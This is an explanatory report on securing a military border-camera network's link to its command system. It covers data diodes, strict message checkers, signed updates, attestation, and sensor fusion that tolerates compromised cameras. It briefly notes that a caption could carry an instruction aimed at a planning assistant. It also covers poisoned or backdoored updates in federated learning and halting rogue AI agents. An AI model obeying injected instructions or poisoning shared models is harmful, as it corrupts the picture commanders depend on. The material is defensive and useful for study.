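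The phrase is accurate in this sense, but it describes only the direction of the flow. It would be just as accurate for two networks with no cable between them. If the cameras sign their reports with a method that a quantum computer can break, an enemy with such a computer could forge reports from all forty cameras without capturing any, and the diode would carry the forgeries to the fusion server. The army would need new signature methods to prevent that, with or without a diode.

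### Where the link fits in a field network

Ideally, each camera would have a diode directly behind it, so that not even the gateway could send anything back to it. This could work for a camera on the wall of a base, with its own fibre to the guardroom. But the cameras in the forest use radio, and military radios normally need two-way traffic because they exchange messages to join the network, agree on frequencies, confirm delivery and find a route around a hill. A transmit-only radio is possible, but it would lose most of these abilities, which matter most when the enemy is jamming.

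The diode therefore usually goes behind the gateway. If the gateway reaches headquarters by radio, the diode has to go at the headquarters end of that connection, just before the fusion server. Everything on the field side remains an ordinary two-way network. The enemy can still log in to the gateway from camera 17, control software there remotely and use it to attack the sector's other nine cameras. Segmentation and isolation inside the devices have to counter these attacks.

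Designers must also choose between one diode for the whole network and one for each sector. A single diode is cheaper, but its sending proxy accepts traffic from all four gateways, so an adversary who takes over that proxy can delay or drop reports from every sector. If each sector has its own diode and sending proxy, losing one affects only a quarter of the cameras.

The diode could instead go further in, between the fusion server and the command system. The fusion server could then request a lost report again from a gateway or another image from a camera. But an attacker in the field could also exchange data with the server in both directions, and one who took it over could falsify the whole picture of the border. For this network, putting the diode before the fusion server seems better, because an occasional lost report does much less harm than a captured fusion server.

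### Size, power and cost

The diode is small. Arbit's receiver is about the size of a finger and fits into a port on existing equipment. BAE Systems' version measures 50 by 120 by 170 millimetres and weighs one kilogram. It comes in models from 100 megabits to 10 gigabits per second, and even the slowest provides at least 600 times what the forty cameras need. Fox Crypto's box runs on 24 volts, which many military vehicles can supply.

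The proxies take up more room and power. *SINA OneWay H*, an entry in NATO's catalogue of security products, covers a complete gateway with proxies. The gateway has two mains power supplies, is rated at 650 watts, and operates between 5 and 55 degrees Celsius. If it drew 650 watts all day, it would use 15.6 kilowatt-hours, so a sector post would need a generator. The post would also need heating in winter. This equipment suits a headquarters much better than a hut near the border. Some products come in tougher versions, including Airbus's software diode, but that one lacks the physical guarantee.

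Public prices are hard to find. Stevens's parts list of three optical units, two network cards, a power supply and some cable suggests that the basic hardware need not cost much. But official requirements rule out most home-made devices. New Zealand's GCSB requires a "high assurance" diode for any one-way gateway into a network classified as confidential or above, even if the data comes from an unclassified source. An army must also buy and maintain the rest of the system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a full cross-domain solution needs vetted staff, specialist administrators and a secure supply chain, and is likely to cost far more to run than other systems of a similar size.

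## How can data be checked before it enters the command system?

A one-way link passes malformed data as readily as genuine reports, so designers try to admit only data simple enough for a small checker to examine in full.

### Why parsers fail

A *parser* is the part of a program that extracts the fields from an incoming message. According to the Fedora Project's *Serialization and Deserialization*, a guide for programmers, parsers are often the most exposed part of an application. They handle data before any security check, often without any user action, and they are hard to write robustly in languages such as C that do not prevent memory errors.

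Suppose a report has a remarks field that starts with a number giving the field's length. Camera 17 could give the length as 60,000 characters but send only 20. A parser that doesn't check the length might read past the field into adjacent memory, or reserve far more memory than the report needs. The guide advises programmers not to reserve large amounts of memory based only on a size field. A format with many optional and nested fields needs dozens of such precautions, and the adversary only has to find one that is missing.

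If the checker and the fusion server parse an ambiguous message differently, the checker may approve one meaning while the server acts on another.

A *verified parser* comes with a mathematical proof, like those for the seL4 kernel. EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, takes a description of a format and generates C code with a machine-checked proof that the code stays within its memory and accepts exactly the messages the description allows. This removes the kind of flaw in the remarks example. It does not help if the description allows messages it should not. The proof also covers only the parser, so the program that receives the parsed data can still mishandle a valid message.

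### One report's way through the boundary

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed a pattern for "importing information from an untrusted source without accidentally importing malware". Its central idea is to separate interpreting complicated data from deciding whether to let it in, two jobs that one program often does alone.

In the border network, the sending proxy first makes the usual protocol break and keeps only the report. A converter, also on the field side, then rewrites the report in a simpler format with a fixed position and length for every data field. The converter has to parse whatever the camera sent, so an adversary may well take it over. The design allows for this because nothing beyond the diode relies on the converter working correctly.

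After the report crosses the diode, an independent checker tests its structure and values. It rejects a report that has the wrong length or an impossible value, such as a bearing of 400 degrees. Because the format is simple, the checker can be a logic circuit with no operating system or general-purpose software for an adversary to take over. The receiving proxy then delivers the report to the fusion server, whose parser receives only the simple format.

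The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, produced with partners from six other countries, does not count a design as "cross domain" if a diode lets in untrusted content that software on the trusted side then makes safe. It expects hardware to verify at least the structure of the content. The border network would not meet this requirement if the receiving proxy were the first machine behind the diode to examine the reports.

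The NCSC also wants checkers to follow a "known good" model, which lets through only the structures and values that the designers expect. Antivirus software instead looks for known bad content. According to the vendor brochure *Secure UK government networks & systems*, that approach cannot adequately protect against new threats, and it needs a channel for regular updates into a network that is supposed to be isolated. A checker for camera reports needs no such updates, because the range of valid bearings does not change.

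If a field contains encoded text, the NCSC advises decoding it and checking the contents instead of only measuring the text's length. For a camera, it is simpler to leave such fields out of the data it sends.

If camera 17 signs its original report and the converter rewrites it, the signature no longer matches. The fusion server would then have to rely on the converter to identify which camera sent each report. The cameras can avoid this by producing and signing reports in the simple format themselves, so that no conversion is needed. The protected side can then check the signature and discard it, passing on only the fields and the camera's number.

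Designers must also decide what happens when a check fails. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends giving the field side no useful information about the failure. If the checker itself breaks, the normal response is to block everything. This protects the fusion server but leaves officers without the data, which may be what an enemy who can cause the failure wants. The Australian agency accepts that some owners will put availability first, and their staff then need an urgent alert and another way to get the data.

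The NCSC published new guidance in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that new patterns for import and export will replace the original ones over time. The new approach still treats the boundary as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The NCSC has promised templates for these designs, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

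### Documents and pictures

Conversion is harder for a file such as a PDF, which can contain fonts, pictures, small programs and other files. *Content disarm and reconstruction* takes the file apart, removes everything that does not conform to the specification for its type, and builds a new file from what remains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says the system should unpack embedded files and treat each one separately. The Centre considers this method more effective than trying to detect malware, where the file format permits it.

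The conversion software has to parse the dangerous original file, so it belongs on the field side of the diode. The agency also recommends resetting such components between sessions. With a reset, an adversary who takes over the converter with one file loses control of it before the next file arrives.

A photograph can go through a similar process. The camera sends it over the radio in a compressed format such as JPEG, and the converter at headquarters unpacks it into a plain grid of pixels. The checker then only needs to confirm that the grid is the right size, so a file crafted to exploit a flaw in JPEG software can attack only the converter. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 7.4 million bits, which would cross a 100-megabit-per-second diode in under a tenth of a second.

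Every combination of pixel values is a valid picture, so even a complete check of a photograph's structure reveals nothing about what it shows.

### How much can a compromised camera choose?

The 500-byte reports in the border network give an adversary up to 4,000 bits to fill. A simple detection needs far fewer:

| Field | Bits | Possible patterns | Patterns the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
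| Class of object | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Bearing, in whole degrees | 9 | 512 | 360 |
| Range, in steps of 10 metres | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Confidence | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Time of day, in seconds | 17 | 131,072 | 86,400 |

These fields total 43 bits, which allows 2<sup>43</sup>, or about 8.8 trillion, possible patterns. The checker rejects more than half of them because they contain impossible values, such as a bearing of 400 degrees or a time 100,000 seconds into the day. If it also compares the time with its own clock and accepts only reports up to nine seconds old, about 470 million patterns remain at any moment, equivalent to 29 bits. However, it will then also reject true reports that the radio network delivers late.

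A report has so few bits that engineers can test the receiving software on every possible one. Testing all 8.8 trillion at 100 million per second would take about a day. This would find any single report that crashes the software from its normal starting state, but not a flaw that appears only after a particular sequence of reports.

A 200-character caption at 8 bits per character adds 1,600 bits, and no computer could ever test all the possible captions. The caption is also long enough to hold an instruction to the planning assistant. An image gives the adversary millions of bits.

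A narrow format limits how much data each report can carry, but not how much a sensor can send over many reports. A camera that reports every second sends about 3.7 million bits a day in these fields. If the enemy already had malicious software on the fusion server, perhaps installed by a supplier, camera 17 could slowly send that software instructions encoded in the bearings and confidence levels it reports. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much data such hidden channels can carry.

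### What the staff lose

An army that refuses captions and pictures loses useful information. Three bits allow only eight classes, so an ambulance and a launcher that the designers had never seen may both be reported as "truck". A caption could add that the truck was towing a bridge section. A picture would let an officer notice that the classifier had mistaken a tractor for a tank before anyone fired at it. The developers would also lose images they could use to improve the classifier.

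Prepared phrases recover part of this. If the camera sends the number of one of 256 stored sentences, such as "vehicle towing a trailer", it needs 8 more bits instead of 1,600. The officers would read sentences the army wrote, and an adversary could only choose among them. But the list wouldn't cover anything the army had not foreseen.

Pictures could go separately to a computer that has no connection to the fusion server or the planning assistant. The NCSC considers diodes useful for bringing hard-to-inspect data into an isolated network, though its examples are logs and recorded network traffic. An officer could look at the picture on the isolated computer and type a conclusion into the command system. This keeps a malicious image away from the server and the assistant, but it needs another screen and somebody with time to look at it, so it suits a few doubtful detections better than forty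 reports a second.

Having people inspect all the data would work badly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the data becomes longer or more frequent.

A strict format can also become outdated. Owl Cyber Defense says the war in Ukraine has changed dramatically about every month and a half, as each side responds to the other's new weapons and tactics. If all eight classes are in use, adding a ninth means changing the format, the cameras' software and the checker. Designers can leave some classes unassigned and have the checker reject them until the army needs them.

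### How governments assess the boundary

An army that connects a secret network to cameras in a forest needs evidence that the boundary enforces its rules. A cross-domain solution combines the diode, converter and checker with logs, monitoring and secure administration, and goes through a formal assessment. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating it as a single appliance that will eliminate the risk.

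The Australian process begins with a threat model and a review of the design. Assessors then look for weaknesses and usually try to break in. A responsible official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and authorise the system. The owner has to keep monitoring it. This approval does not carry over to other uses. An army that had approved a boundary for fixed camera reports would have to assess it again before sending photographs through it.

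Britain has also tied assessment to a specific use. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* describes 13 principles, each setting out a protection against a type of attack. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) includes attacks on network protocols, attacks hidden in content and the unauthorised export of information among the threats they cover. Six new principles have replaced them for new designs, but the NCSC will keep using the old ones in its assurance scheme for some time.

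In the United States, one office sets the requirements and oversees the testing, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page. A product for military or intelligence use must pass a laboratory assessment before the office can add it to its "Baseline List", as Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* explains. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* announcement mentions months of such testing for one system.

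According to Green Hills Software, the office first published its programme of stricter requirements, called "Raise the Bar", in 2018, and a presidential memorandum has required agencies since January 2022 to report their progress and any lack of money that prevents compliance. The requirements put more weight on content filtering and hardware-enforced one-way transfer. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* adds that developers of cross-domain systems should build each function independently, so that one bad component does not defeat the rest, and should leave no way for data to bypass the controls.

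Green Hills and Owl Cyber Defense both sell products for this market, but Owl also concedes some drawbacks. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl expects effects on cost and performance, and expects some vendors to leave. It also describes the new designs as more complex, which is a concern because the Australian agency warns that complexity makes a system harder to assess and may give attackers more to target.

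What an approved product lets through also depends on the rules its owner loads into it. The same hardware that passes 43 bits from a camera could probably pass a 200-character caption if someone configured it to.

### The egg rule

In an example from Owl Cyber Defense, a base with 4,000 soldiers reports that it has consumed 5,000 eggs, when the limit is 200. A hardware-enforced rule catches the figure before it enters an AI model's training data.

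The example shows that the choice of limit matters a lot. Five thousand eggs for 4,000 soldiers is 1.25 each, an ordinary breakfast, while a limit of 200 allows one egg for every 20 soldiers. Unless the base rarely serves eggs, this rule would reject true reports, and the model would learn only from the reports that were left.

Suppose the limit is right and soldiers everywhere eat one egg for every 20 of them. A smaller base with 1,000 soldiers and the same limit would then report 50 eggs. If an adversary changed this to 190, the rule would let it through, and a logistics model that infers troop numbers from food would estimate 3,800 soldiers. Elsewhere in the essay, Owl describes an adversary falsifying egg consumption in this way so that the defenders plan for a "ghost army". Owl's rule would catch the false figure only if it exceeded the limit.

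Tighter rules help somewhat. A minimum would catch a base that suddenly reported two eggs, and a limit on daily change would block a jump from 50 to 190. But an adversary who raised the figure by 5 per cent a day would reach 190 in four weeks without breaking the rule.

If camera 17 is compromised, it could report "no vehicle" when a vehicle is present. The checker has to accept that report because "no vehicle" is one of the camera's eight permitted classes and the road is usually empty. Format and range checks can establish that a report has the right form and possible values, but the command system needs evidence from a source other than camera 17 to find out whether the report is true.

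## How do orders and updates reach the sensors if the link is one-way?

Suppose a patrol finds fresh tracks from a truck column on the road that camera 17 has been reporting as empty. The officers at headquarters want to stop trusting the camera, alert the machines around it and get it repaired. But the diode in front of the fusion server only carries data inwards, so they need another way to reach the field.

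### What has to travel outward

| What travels outward | Rough size | What happens if it never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Order to turn or zoom | A few bytes | The camera keeps watching the wrong place |
| Time signal | A few bytes | The camera's clock drifts |
| New key | Tens of bytes | A stolen key stays useful |
| Notice that a device is no longer trusted | About 100 bytes | Other machines keep accepting the captured device |
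| Security patch | Up to tens of megabytes | A known flaw stays open |
| New model | 10 megabytes for a small classifier | The camera misses new kinds of vehicle |

Without a time signal, a camera's clock can drift until the checker at the boundary rejects all its reports. If the checker accepts only reports up to nine seconds old, this will happen after about five days to a camera whose clock loses 1.7 seconds a day, which is normal for a cheap quartz clock. Cameras can take the time from GPS, but the enemy may jam it.

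Models are the hardest to deliver because of their size. If the radio network can spare 100 kilobits per second, a 10-megabyte classifier takes 13 minutes to broadcast to forty cameras at once, but almost nine hours to send to them one by one. A 3.5-gigabyte vision model would take more than three days even by broadcast.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Speed | New exposure | Typical failure |
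|---|---|---|---|
| No outward traffic | – | None | Software and keys go out of date |
| Hand-carried media | Hours to days | Malware on the media, and danger to the person carrying it | Nobody can reach the camera |
| Separate outward one-way link | Seconds for an order, minutes for a small model | Secrets may leak, and an intruder at headquarters can reach the cameras | The sender cannot tell whether a message arrived |
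| Filtered two-way connection | The same, with confirmation | An adversary in the field may be able to open a session with the command side | One mistake in the filter can expose both sides |

A cheap sensor that runs for a few weeks on one battery can work without receiving any traffic. The army loads it with a model and keys before deployment, and replaces it when the battery dies. But a camera meant to last for years needs patches.

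Hand-carried media, such as memory sticks, create only a temporary connection, which gives an adversary less opportunity than a permanent one. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that moving media between two systems bridges the gap between them and can let malware cross. The danger to headquarters is greatest when the technician returns, because a stick that has been in camera 17 and is then plugged into a headquarters computer bypasses both the diode and the checker. The army can avoid this by never bringing the sticks back.

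For networks classified as secret or above, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires isolated paths for upward and downward traffic, each with independent checks. Inward checks mainly look for harmful data, while outward checks mainly prevent leaks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that fixed-format messages include a classification field, so that the checker can block a secret message bound for an unclassified network.

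Using separate links also lets the officers shut down one without the other. The NCSC points out that a site can keep a diode running during an incident while cutting its other connections. If the officers suspected an intruder at headquarters, they could close the outward link and still receive reports from the cameras.

A filtered two-way connection is the most convenient arrangement because headquarters can see whether an update worked and resend whatever was lost. The NCSC recommends that the protected side start every connection, and that outsiders go through an intermediary machine, only when they need access. Its newer guidance on connecting networks with different levels of trust also covers two-way exchanges between programs, according to Digital Watch. But on the border, a two-way connection would bring back the network session, the one route inwards that the diode completely closes.

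### How two one-way links can form a loop

Suppose the enemy takes over the fusion server with a malformed report. With only an inward diode, the enemy would get no reply. But if the fusion server also sends orders through an outward diode, the enemy's software can use that diode to reply. The enemy then has a two-way connection, even though both diodes are working correctly.

The NCSC calls one version of this design an "anti-pattern", meaning a common solution that engineers should avoid. This version has a diode in each direction, and software on the trusted side processes the untrusted data and manages both flows. An adversary who takes over that software therefore controls both flows.

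Designers can weaken the loop by handling incoming sensor data and outgoing orders on separate machines. If orders come only from a console with no connection to the fusion server, malicious software on the server has no direct way to send data out. The loop then depends on an officer who views the server's picture of the border and types an order. The enemy may trick the officer into turning a camera, but the officer will not send a patrol plan to the sensors in the forest.

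A fixed format limits what can leak if the enemy reaches the outward path. Suppose an order contains only the number of one of forty cameras, a bearing in whole degrees and one of eight zoom settings. That allows 115,200 different orders, so each can carry just under 17 bits of hidden information. If the outward checker allows ten orders a minute, leaking a one-megabyte file would take about 33 days, but a ten-character password would take only five orders, or half a minute. A single order could signal to the enemy that the attack had worked, for example by turning a camera to a particular bearing.

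Separate paths and fixed formats therefore prevent ordinary logins, network scans and the theft of large files, but they cannot prevent every signal from getting out.

### What headquarters can do about camera 17

Without an outward link, the officers can only change how headquarters treats the reports it receives. They can tell the fusion server to ignore camera 17 but keep recording its reports, which may show what the enemy wants the officers to believe. They can also remove the camera's key from the list at the boundary, so the checker rejects its reports. This is safer because the fusion server no longer processes anything from camera 17.

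If the enemy may also control the sector's gateway, blocking one camera is not enough, because the gateway itself can send malformed data. The officers may have to block the whole sector and lose a quarter of their cameras.

Headquarters can't repair camera 17 or warn its neighbours. The gateway still accepts the camera's login, and the enemy can use the camera to attack the other nine in the sector. If neighbouring cameras exchange alerts, cameras 16 and 18 will keep accepting false ones from camera 17. Headquarters also can't turn camera 18 to cover the gap. Somebody has to drive to the gateway and remove the key by hand, or phone the sector post if it is staffed.

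With an outward link, headquarters can broadcast a signed notice that withdraws trust from camera 17's key. The notice is for the gateway and the other cameras, because an enemy who controls camera 17 can ignore it. The enemy can also jam the broadcast. If the cameras relay each other's messages, camera 17 might fail to pass the notice on.

Expiring keys are a partial solution. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* notes that disconnected devices cannot rely on live revocation, and suggests treating access to sensitive material as a renewable lease. Each camera on the border could have a one-day certificate, which is a signed statement that its key is valid. Headquarters would renew every certificate except camera 17's. The other machines would then stop accepting camera 17 within a day, even if they never received the revocation notice.

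However, if an enemy jammed the renewals for a day, all forty cameras' certificates would expire. Certificates that last a week would survive longer jamming, but a captured camera might stay trusted for up to a week. Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), in *Disconnected but resilient*, describe revoking an AI agent's credentials "instantly", which can only work while the machines that check those credentials are connected. They also want operators to be able to halt rogue agents in disconnected places, but describe no method. Expiry would end the agent's access to other machines but would not stop the agent itself.

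### Signed updates

A camera should install an update only if it can check where the update came from. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, describes a design for small devices based on a *manifest*. Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, in *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates*, define this as a short document that describes the new software and protects it. On the border, an update could work as follows:

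1. The developers prepare the new software and a manifest, which states the type of camera it is for and gives a sequence number. A digital signature protects both from changes.
2. The army approves the update and sends it out. The developers cannot send it to the cameras themselves.
3. Each camera checks that a key it trusts made the signature, that the update is for its type, and that the sequence number is higher than that of its current software.
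4. The camera stores the new software beside the old and restarts. A small start-up program, the *bootloader*, checks the new software again before running it. If the check fails, the bootloader starts another valid version.

The signature on an update file protects it however it is sent, so the army can send the same file by broadcast, through a diode or on a memory stick. A compromised gateway cannot alter the file without the cameras detecting the change. Moran adds that the same method can deliver keys and settings.

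A broadcast without replies has to allow for lost data. A 10-megabyte update needs about 7,100 packets of 1,400 bytes. If each camera independently loses one packet in a thousand, a single broadcast will almost certainly leave every camera missing some packets. After two broadcasts, the chance that at least one of the forty cameras still lacks a packet is 25 per cent. After three, it falls to about 0.03 per cent. Real radio losses often come in bursts, so the army should space the broadcasts out over time.

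Headquarters also needs to know which cameras have installed the update. Moran's design includes a *status tracker* for this, which relies on information from the devices. The border cameras could include their software version in their normal reports, which would add a few bits.

The sequence number stops an adversary from reinstalling an old version. Even after version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7, the signature on version 7 is still genuine, and the enemy may have kept a copy. IETF's *A Firmware Update Architecture for IoT* (2020) requires devices to refuse such old but valid software, because an attacker could exploit its flaws to take control. This rule can conflict with recovery, because cameras on which version 8 doesn't work may need to go back to version 7. A camera can therefore wait until the new version has run successfully for a while before permanently ruling out the old one.

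None of this is reliable on a camera the enemy has taken apart. The enemy may have replaced the bootloader and the list of trusted keys, so that camera 17 reports version 8 while running other software. The signatures still protect the other 39 cameras, because camera 17 does not contain the secret key used to sign updates.

The enemy can still learn from the updates. Moran treats encrypting the software as optional and expects attackers to try to extract and study the software. The enemy can compare version 8 with version 7 to find the flaw the army just fixed, then exploit it on cameras that missed the update. Encryption would not help much if camera 17 still had the decryption key.

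### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* lets a device prove which software it runs. When a camera starts, each piece of software calculates a digest of the next piece and stores it in a protected chip. A digest is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the software. Headquarters then sends the camera a random number. The chip signs this number and the digests with a key that should never leave the chip, and headquarters compares the digests with those of approved software. The random number prevents the enemy from reusing an old answer.

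The exchange needs traffic in both directions. Without an outward link, the chip can sign the current time instead of a random number. But an adversary who can set the chip's clock forward while the genuine software is running could collect signatures with future times and use them later.

Attestation is good at exposing simple tampering. If the enemy replaced the software on camera 17 but could not get the key out of the chip, the digests would be wrong, and headquarters would have a strong reason to cut the camera off. Correct digests are much weaker evidence that the camera is safe, because software that an intruder inserts into memory after start-up may leave them unchanged. Microsoft warns that approved software can also load a poisoned model, so the army needs separate evidence of where the model came from and how its developers built it.

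An enemy with physical access might also extract the key and put it in a device that gives the correct responses, or leave the camera intact and put a photograph of an empty road in front of the lens. The camera would still pass attestation, because it would be running the right software.

Sen and Dasgupta note that attestation adds traffic, depends on a reliable system for managing keys, and is complex to use across many kinds of edge hardware. The army might use it on all four gateways but only on those cameras that have a suitable chip.

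### Devices that train a shared model

Orders and updates need only occasional traffic out to the sensors, but federated learning, in which devices train a shared model together, needs regular traffic in both directions. *EdgeAgentX* (Ray, 2025) proposes federated learning for military communication networks. Each radio, drone or sensor has an AI agent that decides, for example, which channel to use or which neighbour should forward a message. The agents learn by trial and error, with a reward for delivering a lot of data quickly and losing little of it.

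After a period of training, each agent sends the numbers that make up its model to a server, which averages them:

θ<sub>global</sub> = (θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub> + … + θ<sub>N</sub>) / N

Here *N* is the number of agents and θ<sub>1</sub> is the model of the first one. The server sends the average back to all the agents, which continue training from it. EdgeAgentX also trains the agents to coordinate by evaluating each agent's actions together with those of the others.

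Ray tested the design in a simulation with 20 moving radios in an area of 5 by 5 kilometres:

| Method | Average delay | Training episodes before results levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns alone | About 40 milliseconds | Nearly 300 |
| Shared model without coordinated training | About 30 milliseconds | About 200 |
| EdgeAgentX | About 25 milliseconds | About 150 |

EdgeAgentX also delivered about 20 per cent more data than the next best of these methods. An imaginary central controller that could see the whole network did better still, with a delay of about 20 milliseconds.

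In another test, 10 per cent of the agents sent malicious updates during training, and an adversary later jammed part of the network. Performance fell by about 5 per cent with the defences in place and by 20 per cent when Ray removed them. The defences include a filter on the server that rejects suspicious updates or gives them less weight.

The results are promising for network performance but weak evidence about security. Ten per cent of 20 agents is only two, and nobody has yet tried the design on real radios. Overall performance is also a poor indicator of whether an attacker has planted a backdoor.

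The averaging formula shows why filtering is difficult. Suppose forty cameras train a model this way, and 39 of them give one of its numbers the value 0.5. If camera 17 sends 40.5, the average rises to 1.5, but a filter would easily catch it. Sending 0.7 instead would raise the average only to 0.505, but that value might pass as a normal difference between cameras, and the enemy could repeat it in every round.

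The updates can also reveal what the cameras saw, since researchers have reconstructed training images from them. *Secure aggregation* prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. However, Sen and Dasgupta point out that this makes it hard for the server to check individual updates for poisoning.

If the border cameras trained a 10-megabyte classifier together, each round would send 400 megabytes inwards and at least 10 megabytes back out. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions could carry this traffic, but they would create the kind of loop that designers want to avoid, and no simple checker could assess the millions of numbers passing through it.

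A safer option is to put the training server on the field side of the diode, so that headquarters receives only reports. EdgeAgentX already allows local servers, for example one per battalion, that combine updates before passing them on. The army would have to protect such a server well, because an adversary who controlled it could change the model on every camera it served.

### The 2025 guidance for industrial networks

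In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine government agencies from seven countries recommend a very different arrangement for power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. They want a plant to push its data out to AI systems that have no persistent access back into the plant's network. If the data goes on to a business network, they recommend transferring it one way and holding it in an audited storage area. These measures are meant to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route for attacks on the plant. In EdgeAgentX, by contrast, the server regularly changes the model on every device.

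The agencies' advice protects the source of the data, but on the border the system that receives the data is more valuable. A diode that carries data into headquarters, with no link back out, would satisfy their advice but leave headquarters exposed to false reports.

The agencies also tell owners to update and validate their AI models regularly, so they do not expect a plant to block all incoming data. They object to access that stays open all the time. The border network could likewise use a narrow outward link for short, fixed messages, such as orders, time signals and notices about captured cameras, and open a larger channel only for scheduled updates. If the larger channel were open for one hour a month, an intruder at headquarters would have very little time to use it, and officers could still withdraw trust from camera 17 at once over the narrow link.

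## What limits the harm from a sensor that sends false but valid reports?

Officers can withdraw trust from camera 17 only once they suspect it, and its network traffic may look normal. The camera signs its reports with its own key, contacts only its gateway, and sends plausible values in the right format. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, call an adversary in this position an insider. The fusion server is the natural place to compare the camera's reports with other evidence, but careless fusion makes the problem worse.

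### How fusion spreads a lie

Suppose five sensors at one post measure the distance to the same truck. Four work correctly and report 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 metres. The enemy controls the fifth, which reports 3,000. If the server takes the mean, it places the truck at 1,404 metres. The command system receives only this figure, so the officers cannot see that one sensor disagreed with the other four. A less conspicuous false report of 1,500 metres would still move the mean to 1,104.

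The median, the middle value when the readings are sorted, is 1,010 metres. The enemy could lower it to 1,000, but no further, by choosing a low number instead of a high one. With two false readings out of five, the median lies within the range of the three honest ones. But if three of the five sensors report 3,000 metres, the median is 3,000, and the server will treat the two honest sensors as faulty.

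Fusion can also count a false report twice. If a neighbouring post includes camera 17's report in its own summary, the server may treat the summary as independent confirmation. Hallyburton and Pajic mention this known problem, which engineers call a rumour. Keeping the original camera's number attached to every report lets the server recognise the repetition.

### How many liars can the network tolerate?

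No sensor is exact, so Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, treats each reading as an interval. If the five sensors are accurate to within 20 metres, a reading of 990 puts the truck between 970 and 1,010 metres away. If at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance must lie in at least four of the five intervals, and only distances from 1,000 to 1,010 metres do. The false interval, from 2,980 to 3,020, does not overlap this range, so the server can also identify the wrong sensor.

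In general, with *n* sensors of which at most *f* are wrong, the result runs from the smallest value that at least *n* − *f* intervals contain to the largest such value. Allowing for more wrong sensors widens the range. With *f* = 2, the same five readings give 990 to 1,020 metres.

A false report that is closer to the other readings can escape detection. If the fifth sensor reports 1,030 metres, its interval overlaps the others, and the result for *f* = 1 widens to between 1,000 and 1,020 metres. This is less precise but still contains the true distance. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) used verification software to prove that Marzullo's interval always contains the correct value. Rushby generally prefers a later method, because its output changes only slightly when the readings change slightly.

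Marzullo's method needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to tolerate *f* compromised ones and keep the result no wider than the widest original interval. That means three sensors to tolerate one compromised sensor and five to tolerate two. This assumes that the server can reject intervals that are too wide, and a checker at the boundary can easily enforce a maximum width. Without that limit, a compromised sensor could report that a truck is between 0 and 10,000 metres away, which is true but useless, and the requirement would rise to 3*f* + 1.

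The number 3*f* + 1 is better known from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In it, generals camped around a city have to agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them are traitors. Suppose a commander orders one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant claims to have been told to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the other is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The paper proves that if messages are unsigned, loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3*f* + 1 generals for *f* traitors. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

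In the border network, one trusted fusion server combines all the reports. Camera 17 therefore cannot send conflicting reports to different recipients, and the server needs only an honest majority, or 2*f* + 1 sensors to tolerate *f* compromised ones. The generals' problem arises again if the army runs several fusion servers that must agree on the same picture, or if the cameras combine their reports without a central server. Signed reports help in those cases because two servers can compare what camera 17 signed and detect the contradiction.

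However, computers can agree on a false report. Lamport and colleagues warn that their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same input, so a missile defence system also needs redundant radars.

Accidental faults also use up some of the tolerance. If fog blinds one of five sensors and the enemy controls another, *f* is two. *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* covers both cases and tries to distinguish faults from attacks, since an army should wait for fog to clear but has to respond to an attacker.

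A majority vote among forty cameras could overrule 19 compromised ones, but only if all forty were watching the same truck. Along a border, perhaps two can see any given stretch of road, and if they disagree, the server can't tell which is wrong. One compromised camera can then invent a column of trucks if the server raises the alarm on either camera's report, or hide a real column if the server requires both. Three overlapping cameras would solve this when only one is compromised, but the army would need more cameras or would have to watch less of the border. Where only camera 17 can see the road, no other camera can outvote it.

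### Experiments with lying vehicles

Researchers have studied a similar problem in connected vehicles, which exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects it cannot see itself. A compromised vehicle can hide a real object or invent one. Some vehicles share finished detections, as the border cameras do. Others share *features*, the intermediate numbers an AI model calculates before it produces a detection.

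Hallyburton and Pajic, partly funded by the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force, designed MATE to run on a trusted central computer. MATE estimates which objects each vehicle or roadside sensor should detect, allowing for anything that blocks its view. If a participant misses objects it should detect, or reports objects that others should detect but don't, MATE reduces the trust assigned to it and gives its reports less weight. In simulated city traffic, MATE identified compromised participants with nearly 90 per cent accuracy and removed 94 per cent of the error that the attacks caused in the shared picture.

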